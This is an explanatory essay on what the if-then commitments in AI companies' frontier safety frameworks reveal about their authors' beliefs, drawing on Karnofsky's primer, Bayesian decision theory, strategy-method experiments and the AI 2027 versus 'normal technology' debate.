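# What if-then commitments reveal about the beliefs behind AI safety proposals

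## What is an if-then commitment, and what would it mean for one to reveal a belief?

An if-then commitment states that if an AI system has a certain capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will delay work on the system until they are. A developer might promise, for instance, that if its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it can reliably stop users from getting that guidance. Most of these commitments appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are AI companies' policies for handling severe risks from their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes them as a key part of such frameworks.

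People who argue about AI risk also give unconditional advice, such as to pause now, keep building, or spend more on security. Readers of that advice learn what its author wants done but have to guess why. An if-then commitment adds a condition. Someone who writes "stop if the model can do X" appears to think that X would be dangerous, and perhaps also that no model can do X yet. If such inferences are reliable, outsiders could use published conditions to work out what companies, researchers and regulators expect AI to do, which is often what they disagree about most.

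### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky analyzed an example of an if-then commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. In 2023, he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea. He did not copy his example from any one company's policy, because he wanted it free of the commercial and legal aims that can affect how a company words its policy.

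The risk in the example is that a language model could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it to kill. Karnofsky quotes an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. A model that could give expert advice would make it available to anyone who can open an account.

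Karnofsky's trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Two endnotes define the terms. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise or experience in the field. A "substantial" chance is, for instance, one above 10 percent. These details matter because a trained biologist needs less help than a novice to reach a 10 percent chance, so weaker models would meet a trigger written around the biologist. Karnofsky left "catastrophically damaging" open but offered Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point. Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), he gave a rough scale, looking for threats with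 a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion.

A commitment also needs a test, because nobody can observe the trigger directly. The ideal experiment would recruit people who fit the description, give them basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Since nobody can run that experiment, testers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, or ask the model questions that are much easier than the real job. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the trigger, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is close. Developers can allow for this by leaving a buffer, so that they are warned before a model reaches the trigger. Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, called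 for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

The example has two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and may store it only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The second safeguard supports the first, since anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes a model refuse. If the developer cannot manage both, it should delay, which means not deploying the model or even storing it. Karnofsky expects that in practice this means pausing further development once there are warning signs.

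### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, published an early general statement of the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023). By "scaling" METR meant pushing AI capabilities beyond anything seen before. It wanted each developer to name the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections it would need, and the tests that would give early warning. The developer would also say whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it had kept its commitments. METR made an exception for a developer that thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. That developer could continue if it said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

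Anthropic (2023) had published its own Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements at each level. Anthropic placed existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 but promised to write that level's safeguards before reaching level 3. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

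The phrase "if-then commitments" was in use by October 2023. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major AI companies to state which safety measures they would take if they found specific "red-line" capabilities in their systems. It proposed this as an interim measure until regulation arrived, and called for independent scrutiny of the details. Karnofsky, whose primer did much to explain the term, credits an earlier paper with the phrase.

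Two more companies soon had frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), released in December, rated models from low to critical in four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop further only those that scored high or below. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's version the following May. It defined a Critical Capability Level as the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and the company planned tests to warn when a model was approaching one. The "then" part was looser than in the other two policies, because the company would decide case by case which safeguards belonged to which level.

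On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. All sixteen promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies at that point, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework and added a further tier of capability levels in April 2026.

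### Beliefs, values and prescriptions

A single sentence about AI safety can combine empirical beliefs, value judgements and prescriptions. An empirical belief is a view about how the world is or would be, such as "a model with this ability would give a novice a one-in-five chance of building the weapon". It is true or false regardless of who holds it. Many of the beliefs relevant here are conditional. They concern what would happen if a capability arrived, and a person can hold them without any view about when it will. A value judgement concerns how much outcomes matter, such as how long a delay to medical research is worth accepting for a given reduction in the risk of a pandemic. A prescription is a statement of what someone should do. Because it depends on both beliefs and values, it is hard to infer the belief from the prescription.

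Karnofsky's test for when a trigger is worth having shows how the pieces fit. In principle, he writes, the safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, where the cost includes delaying the benefits of AI. With one addition, that becomes

w × (p₀ − p₁) × D > C

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe without the safeguards, p₁ the chance with them, D the damage a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of the safeguards. These are all matters of belief. The addition is w, the weight a person gives to a dollar of catastrophic damage against a dollar of ordinary cost, and w is a value judgement.

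Suppose safeguards against a catastrophe would cost $5 billion, and the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage. Ana thinks the safeguards would lower its probability by 10 percentage points, and she weighs all dollars alike, so she values them at $10 billion. Ben thinks they would lower it by only 1 point, but he gives catastrophic losses ten times the weight because a society may never recover from them, so he also values the safeguards at $10 billion. Both would support requiring them, though their estimates of the risk reduction differ by a factor of ten. A third person who shared all of Ben's beliefs but weighed all dollars alike would value the safeguards at $1 billion and oppose requiring them.

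The same thing can happen without any arithmetic. One person calls for a pause because she expects people to lose control of an AI system within a few years. Another doesn't expect this, but wants a pause because companies release products faster than lawmakers can deal with fraud and lost jobs. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause on advanced AI development. Because everyone signed the same text, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) had to interview early signatories for *Why They're Worried* to examine their motives. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends that people with near-term and long-term concerns about AI work together through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from legal scholarship for agreement on a policy without agreement on the reasons.

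The condition in an if-then commitment, too, mixes belief with risk tolerance. The 10 percent in Karnofsky's trigger is the chance of success at which he would want strong safeguards, so it depends on how much risk he will tolerate as well as on how many people he believes would try and how much harm they would do. He acknowledges that "judgment calls about likelihood and risk tolerance" will always play a large role in the choice of commitments. The 10 percent is not a forecast of when a model will reach that threshold, though he says separately that even the best models in 2024 likely fell short.

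Some companies did give reasons for their thresholds. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes in his Carnegie Endowment primer, gave a rationale for its threshold on helping amateurs with biological weapons, and OpenAI's 2023 framework gave one for each risk level. For the "high" level of weapons risk, OpenAI argued that letting people with basic training create such threats would greatly widen access to them, and that materials are less of an obstacle for biological and chemical weapons than for other kinds. These are beliefs that an expert could dispute. In the same sentence, OpenAI concluded that the increase "requires drastic action", which is a prescription. That conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much added risk is too much, which OpenAI did not state.

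### What a reader would want to know

One question is whether conditions make an author's beliefs legible, meaning that an outsider can work them out from what the author has published. There is some reason to hope so, because METR pointed out that a developer adopting a policy of this kind has to take a position on which capabilities its present protections could not handle, what it would have to improve, and which tests matter most. A company that only promises to be careful doesn't have to decide any of these things.

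But the people who designed these commitments also wanted them to work for those who disagree. METR meant them to appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it too early to worry, and Karnofsky sees it as an advantage that a company can adopt one without taking a side on whether major risks are imminent. Since people with either view could sign, a signature does not show which view the signatory holds. The published reasoning has not shown this either. In December 2024 Karnofsky observed that companies had published their triggers with little explanation of how they arrived at them. He did not blame them, since waiting for thorough research could have taken years. The Seoul signatories had nonetheless agreed to accompany their thresholds with an explanation of how they chose them.

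The other question is whether authors choose their conditions strategically. METR hoped that adopting a good policy would be a strong and reliable signal that a developer would notice danger and respond to it. If regulators, recruits or customers think better of companies that send this signal, a company has reason to send it whatever it believes. Anthropic had several audiences in mind when it announced its first policy. It assured customers that their access to its products would not suffer, and it hoped that competitors would adopt the same standard. None of this shows that Anthropic's triggers misstated its beliefs. But a high trigger is ambiguous, since a company may set it because it thinks lesser capabilities are harmless or because it does not want to stop.

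## How much can a reader infer from a flat recommendation, and how much from a conditional one?

Suppose for now that people who give advice about AI are candid and recommend whatever follows from their beliefs and values. Even then, different beliefs can lead to the same advice, as they did for Ana and Ben. An example with a few made-up numbers can show which of those beliefs a reader could tell apart if the advice were conditional.

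### Three people who say "pause now"

The cost-benefit test in the previous section treated the fall in risk as a single quantity. For a pause in AI development it helps to split that quantity into parts. An author recommends a pause when

p × h × r × L > C

where p is the chance that a dangerous capability arrives soon, h the chance of catastrophe if it does, r the share of that risk that a pause would remove, L the loss in a catastrophe, and C the cost of pausing. The first three are beliefs. L and C mix beliefs with values, since they depend both on what people would lose and on how much the author minds. Let L be 100 and C be 1, so that a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as a pause.

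Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen agree about L and C. (Ana and Ben hold different beliefs here than in the earlier example.) Ana puts p, the chance that the capability arrives soon, at 0.9, but she sees only a 0.05 chance of catastrophe if it does. She thinks a pause would remove half the risk. Ben agrees with her about the pause, but he puts p at 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe if the capability arrives at 0.5. Chen shares Ana's estimate of p and Ben's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but she thinks a pause would remove only a twentieth of the risk, perhaps because she expects other developers to carry on. Multiplying out gives 2.25 for Ana, 2.5 for Ben and 2.25 for Chen. All of these exceed 1, so all three say "pause now".

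A reader who knows L and C can infer that p × h × r is above 0.01. None of the three factors can exceed 1, so each must also be above 0.01. For instance, the author must think the capability has more than a one in a hundred chance of arriving. This is a weak conclusion, but it would be stronger if C were larger. Someone who recommends a pause now when C is 20 must put each factor above 0.2.

### Adding a condition

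We can also ask the three what they would do in two hypothetical situations. In the first, the capability is already present, and a pause costs 5 because many businesses have come to rely on AI. In the second, the capability is present and a pause is certain to work, but it costs 10. The capability's presence sets p to 1 in both situations, and the certainty that the pause will work sets r to 1 in the second. Each number below is the expected benefit of a pause, which the author compares with its cost.

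| | p | h | r | Now, cost 1 | Capability present, cost 5 | Capability present, pause certain to work, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.25, yes | 2.5, no | 5, no |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5, yes | 25, yes | 50, yes |
| Chen | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.25, yes | 2.5, no | 50, yes |

The pairs of answers are no/no, yes/yes and no/yes, so a reader can tell the three apart. Ana turns down even a pause that is certain to work, so she puts h at 0.1 or less. Chen accepts that pause, which puts her h above 0.1, but she refuses the ordinary one. Her h × r is therefore at most 0.05, and her r must be below 0.5. She takes the danger seriously but doubts the remedy, which a reader could not have learned from hearing her say "pause now".

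The higher costs matter because all three would have had to say yes if the pause still cost 1 once the capability was present. Anyone who would accept a cost of 1 to guard against a capability that may never come will also accept it when the capability is certainly here. So a reader learns nothing new when someone who already wants a pause adds that they would want one at the same cost if the capability arrived. A conditional statement tells the reader something new when it concerns a harder choice than the present one, or when it comes from someone who does not want a pause today.

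### The missing forecast

Once a question stipulates that the capability is present, the author's p has no effect on the answer. Imagine a twin of Ben who differs from him only in thinking that the capability is 90 percent likely to arrive soon. The twin's expected benefits in the two conditional cases are 25 and 50, exactly Ben's, and both men say yes to both questions. Yet one of them thinks the danger is probably imminent, and the other thinks it probably is not. (Real people whose forecasts differ this much do sign the same commitments.)

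To recover p, the reader also needs to know what the author would do now, before anyone knows whether the capability will come. Ben would pay up to 2.5 for a pause now and up to 25 once the capability was present, so his p is 2.5/25, or 0.1. His twin would pay up to 22.5 now and the same 25 later, so the twin's p is 0.9. Authors rarely publish the most they would pay, but yes-or-no answers to specific prices put limits on it. Ana would pay 1 now but refuse to pay 5 later, so her p must be above 0.2. Someone who would pay 5 later but refuses to pay 1 now must have a p below 0.2.

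A single statement of the form "if the capability is present, pause" is not strictly more informative than the flat "pause now", because the flat statement lets a reader infer something that the conditional one doesn't. "Pause now" at least rules out a p below 0.01, while the conditional statement is compatible with any p, including zero. Readers will often guess that someone who makes only the conditional statement thinks a pause today would be premature. That may be true, but the writer may also have left out the present because they were writing about something else.

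A full policy does pass the test. Such a policy states what the author would do in every state of knowledge, including the present state of not knowing.

A conditional policy includes the flat recommendation as one of its entries, so a reader can infer at least as much from the policy as from the recommendation alone, and more whenever the other entries concern harder choices.

Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) bases a theory of belief on plans of this kind. Each plan gives an action and a bet for every observation a person might make, including "no new information". Karni proved that if someone's ranking of all such plans satisfies certain axioms, only one set of prior probabilities fits the ranking. One axiom requires a person's preferences among bets when no information arrives to match their preferences when information arrives but they cannot use it to choose the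 bet. A published policy reveals much less than a complete ranking, because its author picks one plan and does not say how the rest compare. Still, an author's forecast affects what they would do without new information, so a policy that omits this case leaves the forecast out.

### Chances and stakes

Even a full policy can fail to separate h from L. Dana agrees with Ana about p and r, but she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.005, a tenth of Ana's figure, and the loss at 1,000, ten times Ana's. Because h × L is 5 for both women, they give the same answer to every question in the table and would do so at any other cost. A reader who assumed that Dana's L was 100 would infer an h of 0.05, ten times her actual estimate.

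Decision theorists know this difficulty from a long tradition, including the work of Leonard Savage, of inferring people's beliefs from the bets they accept. Someone who would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain more likely. But this assumes that $100 is worth as much to them in the rain as in the dry. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives the example of an election expert who believes that a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no payment could matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who used her bets to forecast the election would be misled.

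*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas 2022) describes a milder case, in which a woman gives her paralyzed husband a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose a dollar would then be worth nine times as much to her. Since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1, she would be indifferent between winning a dollar if he recovers and winning one if he does not. An observer who assumed a dollar was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she gave him a 50 percent chance.

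The general proof is short, and Karni sets it out. In Savage's theory a person values an option by taking each possible state of the world, multiplying its probability π(s) by the utility u of what they would get in that state, and adding up the products. Now choose any positive number γ(s) for each state, and replace the probabilities and utilities with

π̂(s) = π(s) × γ(s) / E(γ) and û(x, s) = u(x) / γ(s)

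where E(γ) is the average of γ, which keeps the new probabilities adding up to one. Every product changes by the same factor, so the person ranks all options exactly as before. Savage's theory yields a single set of probabilities only because he adopted the convention that a given prize has the same utility in every state, and no choice that a person makes between ordinary bets could show the convention to be wrong.

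The division that recovered Ben's p relied on the same convention, assuming that a unit of cost matters equally to him whether or not the capability has arrived. Suppose instead that it matters twice as much once the capability is here, because a pause would then hold up more useful work. Ben would accept a cost of only 12.5 for a pause then, and about 2.27 now. Dividing 2.27 by 12.5 gives 0.18, nearly double his real forecast. A reader can therefore infer more from a full policy than from a flat recommendation, but not everything its author believes.

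Savage called the problem serious. In a letter that Tsakas quotes, he told the economist Robert Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Jacques Drèze looked for a better approach in cases where people can influence the outcome. According to Karni, Drèze allowed that people may strictly prefer to learn the result of a lottery before the state of the world, and took this preference as a sign that they believe they can affect the state. Recommending a pause is also an attempt to affect the state, but how much an author would give up for one still depends on h × L, so it does not distinguish Ana from Dana. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that the problem has solutions even where people have no influence. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that an analyst can recover both beliefs and utilities by comparing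 patterns in people's choices under two levels of information, one strictly better than the other.

In *Belief Identification by Proxy* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), Tsakas proposes a remedy that uses conditional questions. Suppose the paralyzed man takes part in a drug trial with a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo, and his wife thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovery on the placebo and 30 percent on the drug. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he received, so her bets on that question, conditional on his health, are not distorted. Those bets would show that she thinks there is a 25 percent chance he had the placebo if he recovers and about a 56 percent chance if he does not. An analyst who knows that the overall chance of a placebo is 50 percent can work out that she gives recovery a 20 percent chance overall, because 25 and 56 average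 to 50 only with that weighting. It follows that she gives him a 10 percent chance of recovery on the placebo, which is the belief the analyst wanted to learn.

This method would be hard to use on Ana and Dana, because a bet that pays out after a catastrophe is informative only if the winner would still have a use for the money. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the two women come to the position of the election expert. One could instead ask how much they would pay for a pause if catastrophe were certain without it and the pause were certain to prevent it. Ana would pay up to 100 and Dana up to 1,000, and the reader could then work out h for each. But nobody can watch them make that choice, and Baccelli argues that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond what people actually choose. The reader would then be relying on the author's word, so the author might as well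 publish the probability.

### Do people do what they said they would?

In the model so far, people do what they said they would do if the condition came true. But an if-then statement is a plan, and people may not follow it. Experimental economists have studied this on a small scale for decades. In most experiments on games where players take turns, a player sees the other's move and then responds, which economists call the direct-response method. Under the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, players say in advance what they would do in every situation that could arise. In Selten's version, they first played the game for a while, then wrote out a complete strategy, and could revise it as the experiment went on. Later experimenters mostly dropped the practice rounds and just asked for the conditional choices.

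The strategy method is attractive because it lets researchers learn about situations that seldom occur. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game with 66 pairs of players in which only five of the first movers passed the decision to their partner. Direct response would have produced five observations of the partners' decisions, while the strategy method produced 66. If-then commitments are attractive for a similar reason, because they concern capabilities that may not exist yet.

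Brandts and Charness collected every comparison of the two methods they could find. Sixteen of the 29 found no difference in behaviour, four found a difference, and nine gave mixed results. In one typical case of agreement, people in a public-goods game filled in a table saying how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, and their average contributions were almost identical when they played for real. The disagreements could be large. In one game where punishing a selfish partner was cheap, 42 percent of players did so after seeing the selfish move, but none did when planning for it. In all five studies that allowed a comparison, people punished more when responding to an actual move than when planning for a possible one.

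A few of the experiments let players revise their plan once they knew which situation had arisen. These most resemble a company's published commitment, which the company has to carry out itself and can amend. Revisions were usually rare. Two of 63 people changed a decision about insurance, and 12 of 80 changed their response in a trust game where doing so cost a little. In an experiment on dividing a sum of money, players named the smallest offer they would accept and could reconsider when the offer came. They reconsidered about 6 percent of the time, most often when the offer was just below their minimum.

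People departed from their plans more often when the plans came from someone else. In a cooperation game that Brandts and Charness describe, people wrote a strategy and also made an actual choice. Three of 31 choices departed from the strategy the person had written. When the experimenters recommended a strategy that punished uncooperative players, eight of 30 did. Typically, the participant had adopted the recommended strategy but then didn't punish when it required punishment. The numbers are small, but the pattern matters for commitments that many organizations copy from a common template.

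The survey also bears on how single conditions compare with full policies, since all four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons in which people made at most two conditional choices. Among the 16 with three or more, ten found no difference and six were mixed. Brandts and Charness drew only a cautious conclusion from this pattern, because the studies differed in many other ways and journals may have favoured some results over others.

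Studies since 2011 have raised more doubts about the method in some games and fewer in others. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if players care only about money. Someone may also get satisfaction from vowing to reject an insulting offer, even if no such offer comes. In their laboratory experiment on dividing one euro, responders were 18 percentage points more likely to accept an offer they had received than one they were planning for. The gap grew to 27 points when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject" instead of "proposer" and "respondent". These planners were harsher than people facing a real offer, whereas planners in the earlier punishment studies were more lenient, so one cannot correct for the difference by assuming that plans always err in the same direction.

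Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, found another way a condition can alter an answer. They gave members of a German online panel €10 each and let them transfer any part of it to a partner, who would receive double. Participants first said how much they expected the partner to transfer, then chose their own transfer, and then filled in a table of what they would give for each amount the partner might send. On average they gave €5.94, but their tables implied that, given what they expected, they would have given €4.72. In a second study, Columbus and Böhm found that people thought it most appropriate to give half when the choice was unconditional, and to match the partner when it was conditional. The condition changed which standard people applied, although it was meant to fix their beliefs without affecting their values. If something similar happens with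 AI, a person asked about pausing today may judge a pause by its benefits, while the same person asked about a hypothetical may judge it by whether others would pause.

Other recent experiments found little or no distortion. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), players decided whether to cooperate under both methods, and the method made no significant difference. The largest test, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), had over 8,000 participants play two simple games. They were about as likely to reward cooperation and reject unfair offers under either method. Under the strategy method, they were less likely to reward a partner who had betrayed them or to reject a fair offer, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes. A person's stated plan may sometimes show what they want more clearly than their actions do.

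Chen and Roel (2019), who registered the plan for that experiment, suggested in *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method* that some people cannot think conditionally, and the design began from this worry. A player who expects selfishness may answer ungenerously even when asked about a generous move, because the expectation affects every answer. In the model's terms, p would then influence answers that are supposed to exclude it. Chen and Roel also considered the opposite possibility, that selfish players give generous answers about events they think unlikely, since such answers risk little and make them look good.

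How much of a plan people have to write down can also affect their choices. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, studied games in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or to pass. Every participant played turn by turn, with a complete plan, and with a reduced plan. The complete plan stated a choice for every turn in advance, including turns that the participant's own earlier choices would prevent them from reaching. The reduced plan left out these redundant choices. Standard theory treats the two kinds of plan as equivalent. Across six games, people ended the game later with reduced plans than in turn-by-turn play, while complete plans differed significantly from turn-by-turn play in only one game.

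Selten's own use of his method gives another reason for caution. In *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players* (Uhlich, Mitzkewitz and Selten, 1997), experienced players wrote complete strategies for two firms competing over 20 periods. The typical strategy contained no forecast of the rival's behaviour and no attempt to maximize profit. The player had picked a division of the market that seemed fair, then answered each move towards or away from it with a similar move. A reader who assumed that these players were weighing probabilities against payoffs, as Ana, Ben and Chen do, could have calculated a forecast from each strategy, but the player would not have made that forecast.

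## Why can people with opposite forecasts sign the same commitment?

If one person expects a dangerous capability next year and another expects it in 2060, any plan for today will probably strike one of them as too weak or the other as wasteful. Karnofsky argues in his Carnegie Endowment primer that an if-then commitment can avoid this problem. Someone who thinks a model will soon be able to coach a novice through making a weapon expects the commitment to require strong safeguards. Someone who thinks this is decades away, or will never happen, expects it to require little beyond some testing. Both can sign even though they disagree about how much the commitment will end up requiring.

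Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, had already argued this more broadly. He hoped to win over people who find catastrophic risks far-fetched, people who expect the risks soon but think safety research will keep up, and people who think the risks are small and care more about the United States staying ahead. He held none of these views himself. He saw more than a 10 percent chance of AI transforming the world within a few years, and wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause at once. But he doubted he could build a large coalition for such a pause, and was unsure whether a partial pause, covering only some countries or only large training runs, would do any good.

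Karnofsky, a leading advocate of if-then commitments, also favoured the flat recommendation. Readers know this only because he stated his position when asked. He also disclosed that his marriage to Anthropic's president gives him a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. Some campaigners for an immediate pause complain that people with views like his mislead the public when they promote conditional policies more loudly than their own alarm. Karnofsky replied that agreeing on some conditions for a pause doesn't mean agreeing that no others would justify one.

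### The price of signing

As the previous section explained, an author's forecast has no effect on what they would do once the capability is present. But people sign a commitment before they know whether the capability will come, and they pay for the testing either way. Let T be the cost of testing, S the cost of the safeguards, and B the benefit of the safeguards if the capability arrives. Someone who gives the capability a probability p of arriving should expect the commitment to do more good than harm when

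p × (B − S) > T

Suppose B is 10, S is 5 and T is 0.1. Then anyone with a p above 0.02 would sign, including both a person who thinks the capability is 5 percent likely and a person who thinks it is 90 percent likely. Their signatures show only that each puts p above 2 percent. If testing were more burdensome, with T at 1, only people with a p above 0.2 would sign. Less burdensome testing therefore attracts more signatories but reveals less about what each of them expects.

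Anyone who signs sincerely believes that B is greater than S, meaning that the safeguards would be worth their cost if the capability appeared. The signature doesn't show how much greater they think B is.

Refusing to sign is also ambiguous, because people might refuse for opposite reasons. The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges that people who think the risks are huge and imminent may find no such framework cautious enough, because testers can probably never rule out a dangerous capability altogether. It also mentions people who think weighing an innovation's costs and benefits in advance is never useful.

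A reader also can't infer a signatory's forecast from their opposition to pausing today. *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists reasons people give for waiting. They say that current models aren't dangerous yet, and that a later pause would give safety researchers more advanced AI to work with. They also worry that the world will tolerate only a few months of pausing in total, or that an early pause followed by no disaster would turn the public against safety work. The post questions all of these reasons, but someone who expects dangerous AI next year could give any of them.

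### Two camps compare forecasts

In April 2025, two widely read essays set out opposite expectations for AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, which soon leads to AI far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

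Two months later, both groups of authors put their names to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It came out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

Much of what they agreed on was conditional. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do. Both groups accepted that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. They also agreed that rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret. They thought AI systems might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a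 flight reliably at the end of 2029, and that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They all wanted independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems.

Nobody could tell from the conditional claims which camp an author belonged to. The difference shows in the forecasts, which the article gives separately. Kapoor and Narayanan expected that for at least 50 years there would be many jobs at which people outperform the best AI. They thought developers could not produce strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, two to four years later than their medians in April.

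Even the shared claim about strong AGI plays a different part in each camp's thinking. *AI 2027* treats a future with strong AGI as more likely than not. Kapoor and Narayanan say that in such a future their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. Their claim about that future therefore describes what they would believe after abandoning their present view, and it shows little about how they think AI works now.

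The forecasts changed a good deal in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only a slight further shift in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had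 given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organization to study what slows AI's effects on society. They still expected the speed of human and organizational change to matter more than progress in capabilities, but they did not dismiss the possibility of AI improving itself and wanted better evidence about it. In July, Narayanan (2026) had said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology view was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. He added that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

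After a year of new evidence, one camp no longer holds the forecast both once shared, that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. The conditional claims were easy to agree on, and neither camp has any reason to withdraw them now, because they don't depend on the question that divides the two camps.

### From company policies to a treaty

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues applied the compromise argument to government policy in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), a later version of the 2023 paper that called for if-then commitments. They wanted measures that would be "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines", so they proposed rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. They also wanted developers to submit safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments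 that a system's risks are acceptable. Showing that a system is safe is easier when it can't do much, so a person who expects AI to stay limited has little reason to object.

The paper makes only a weak claim about timing. It says people must take seriously the possibility of highly powerful general AI "within the current decade or the next", and people with a wide range of forecasts could sign that. Its unconditional advice reveals more about the beliefs behind it, because it calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That would be very expensive immediately, and someone who thought advanced AI had almost no chance of arriving in the next few decades would be unlikely to ask for it.

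The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty takes the idea further. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes it as a plan to pause AI when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, decide that its risks have become unacceptable. The Observatory first proposed it in *Time* in 2024, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the details. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would come under oversight. Public institutes would test it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the governments that signed the treaty would have to make sure development stopped.

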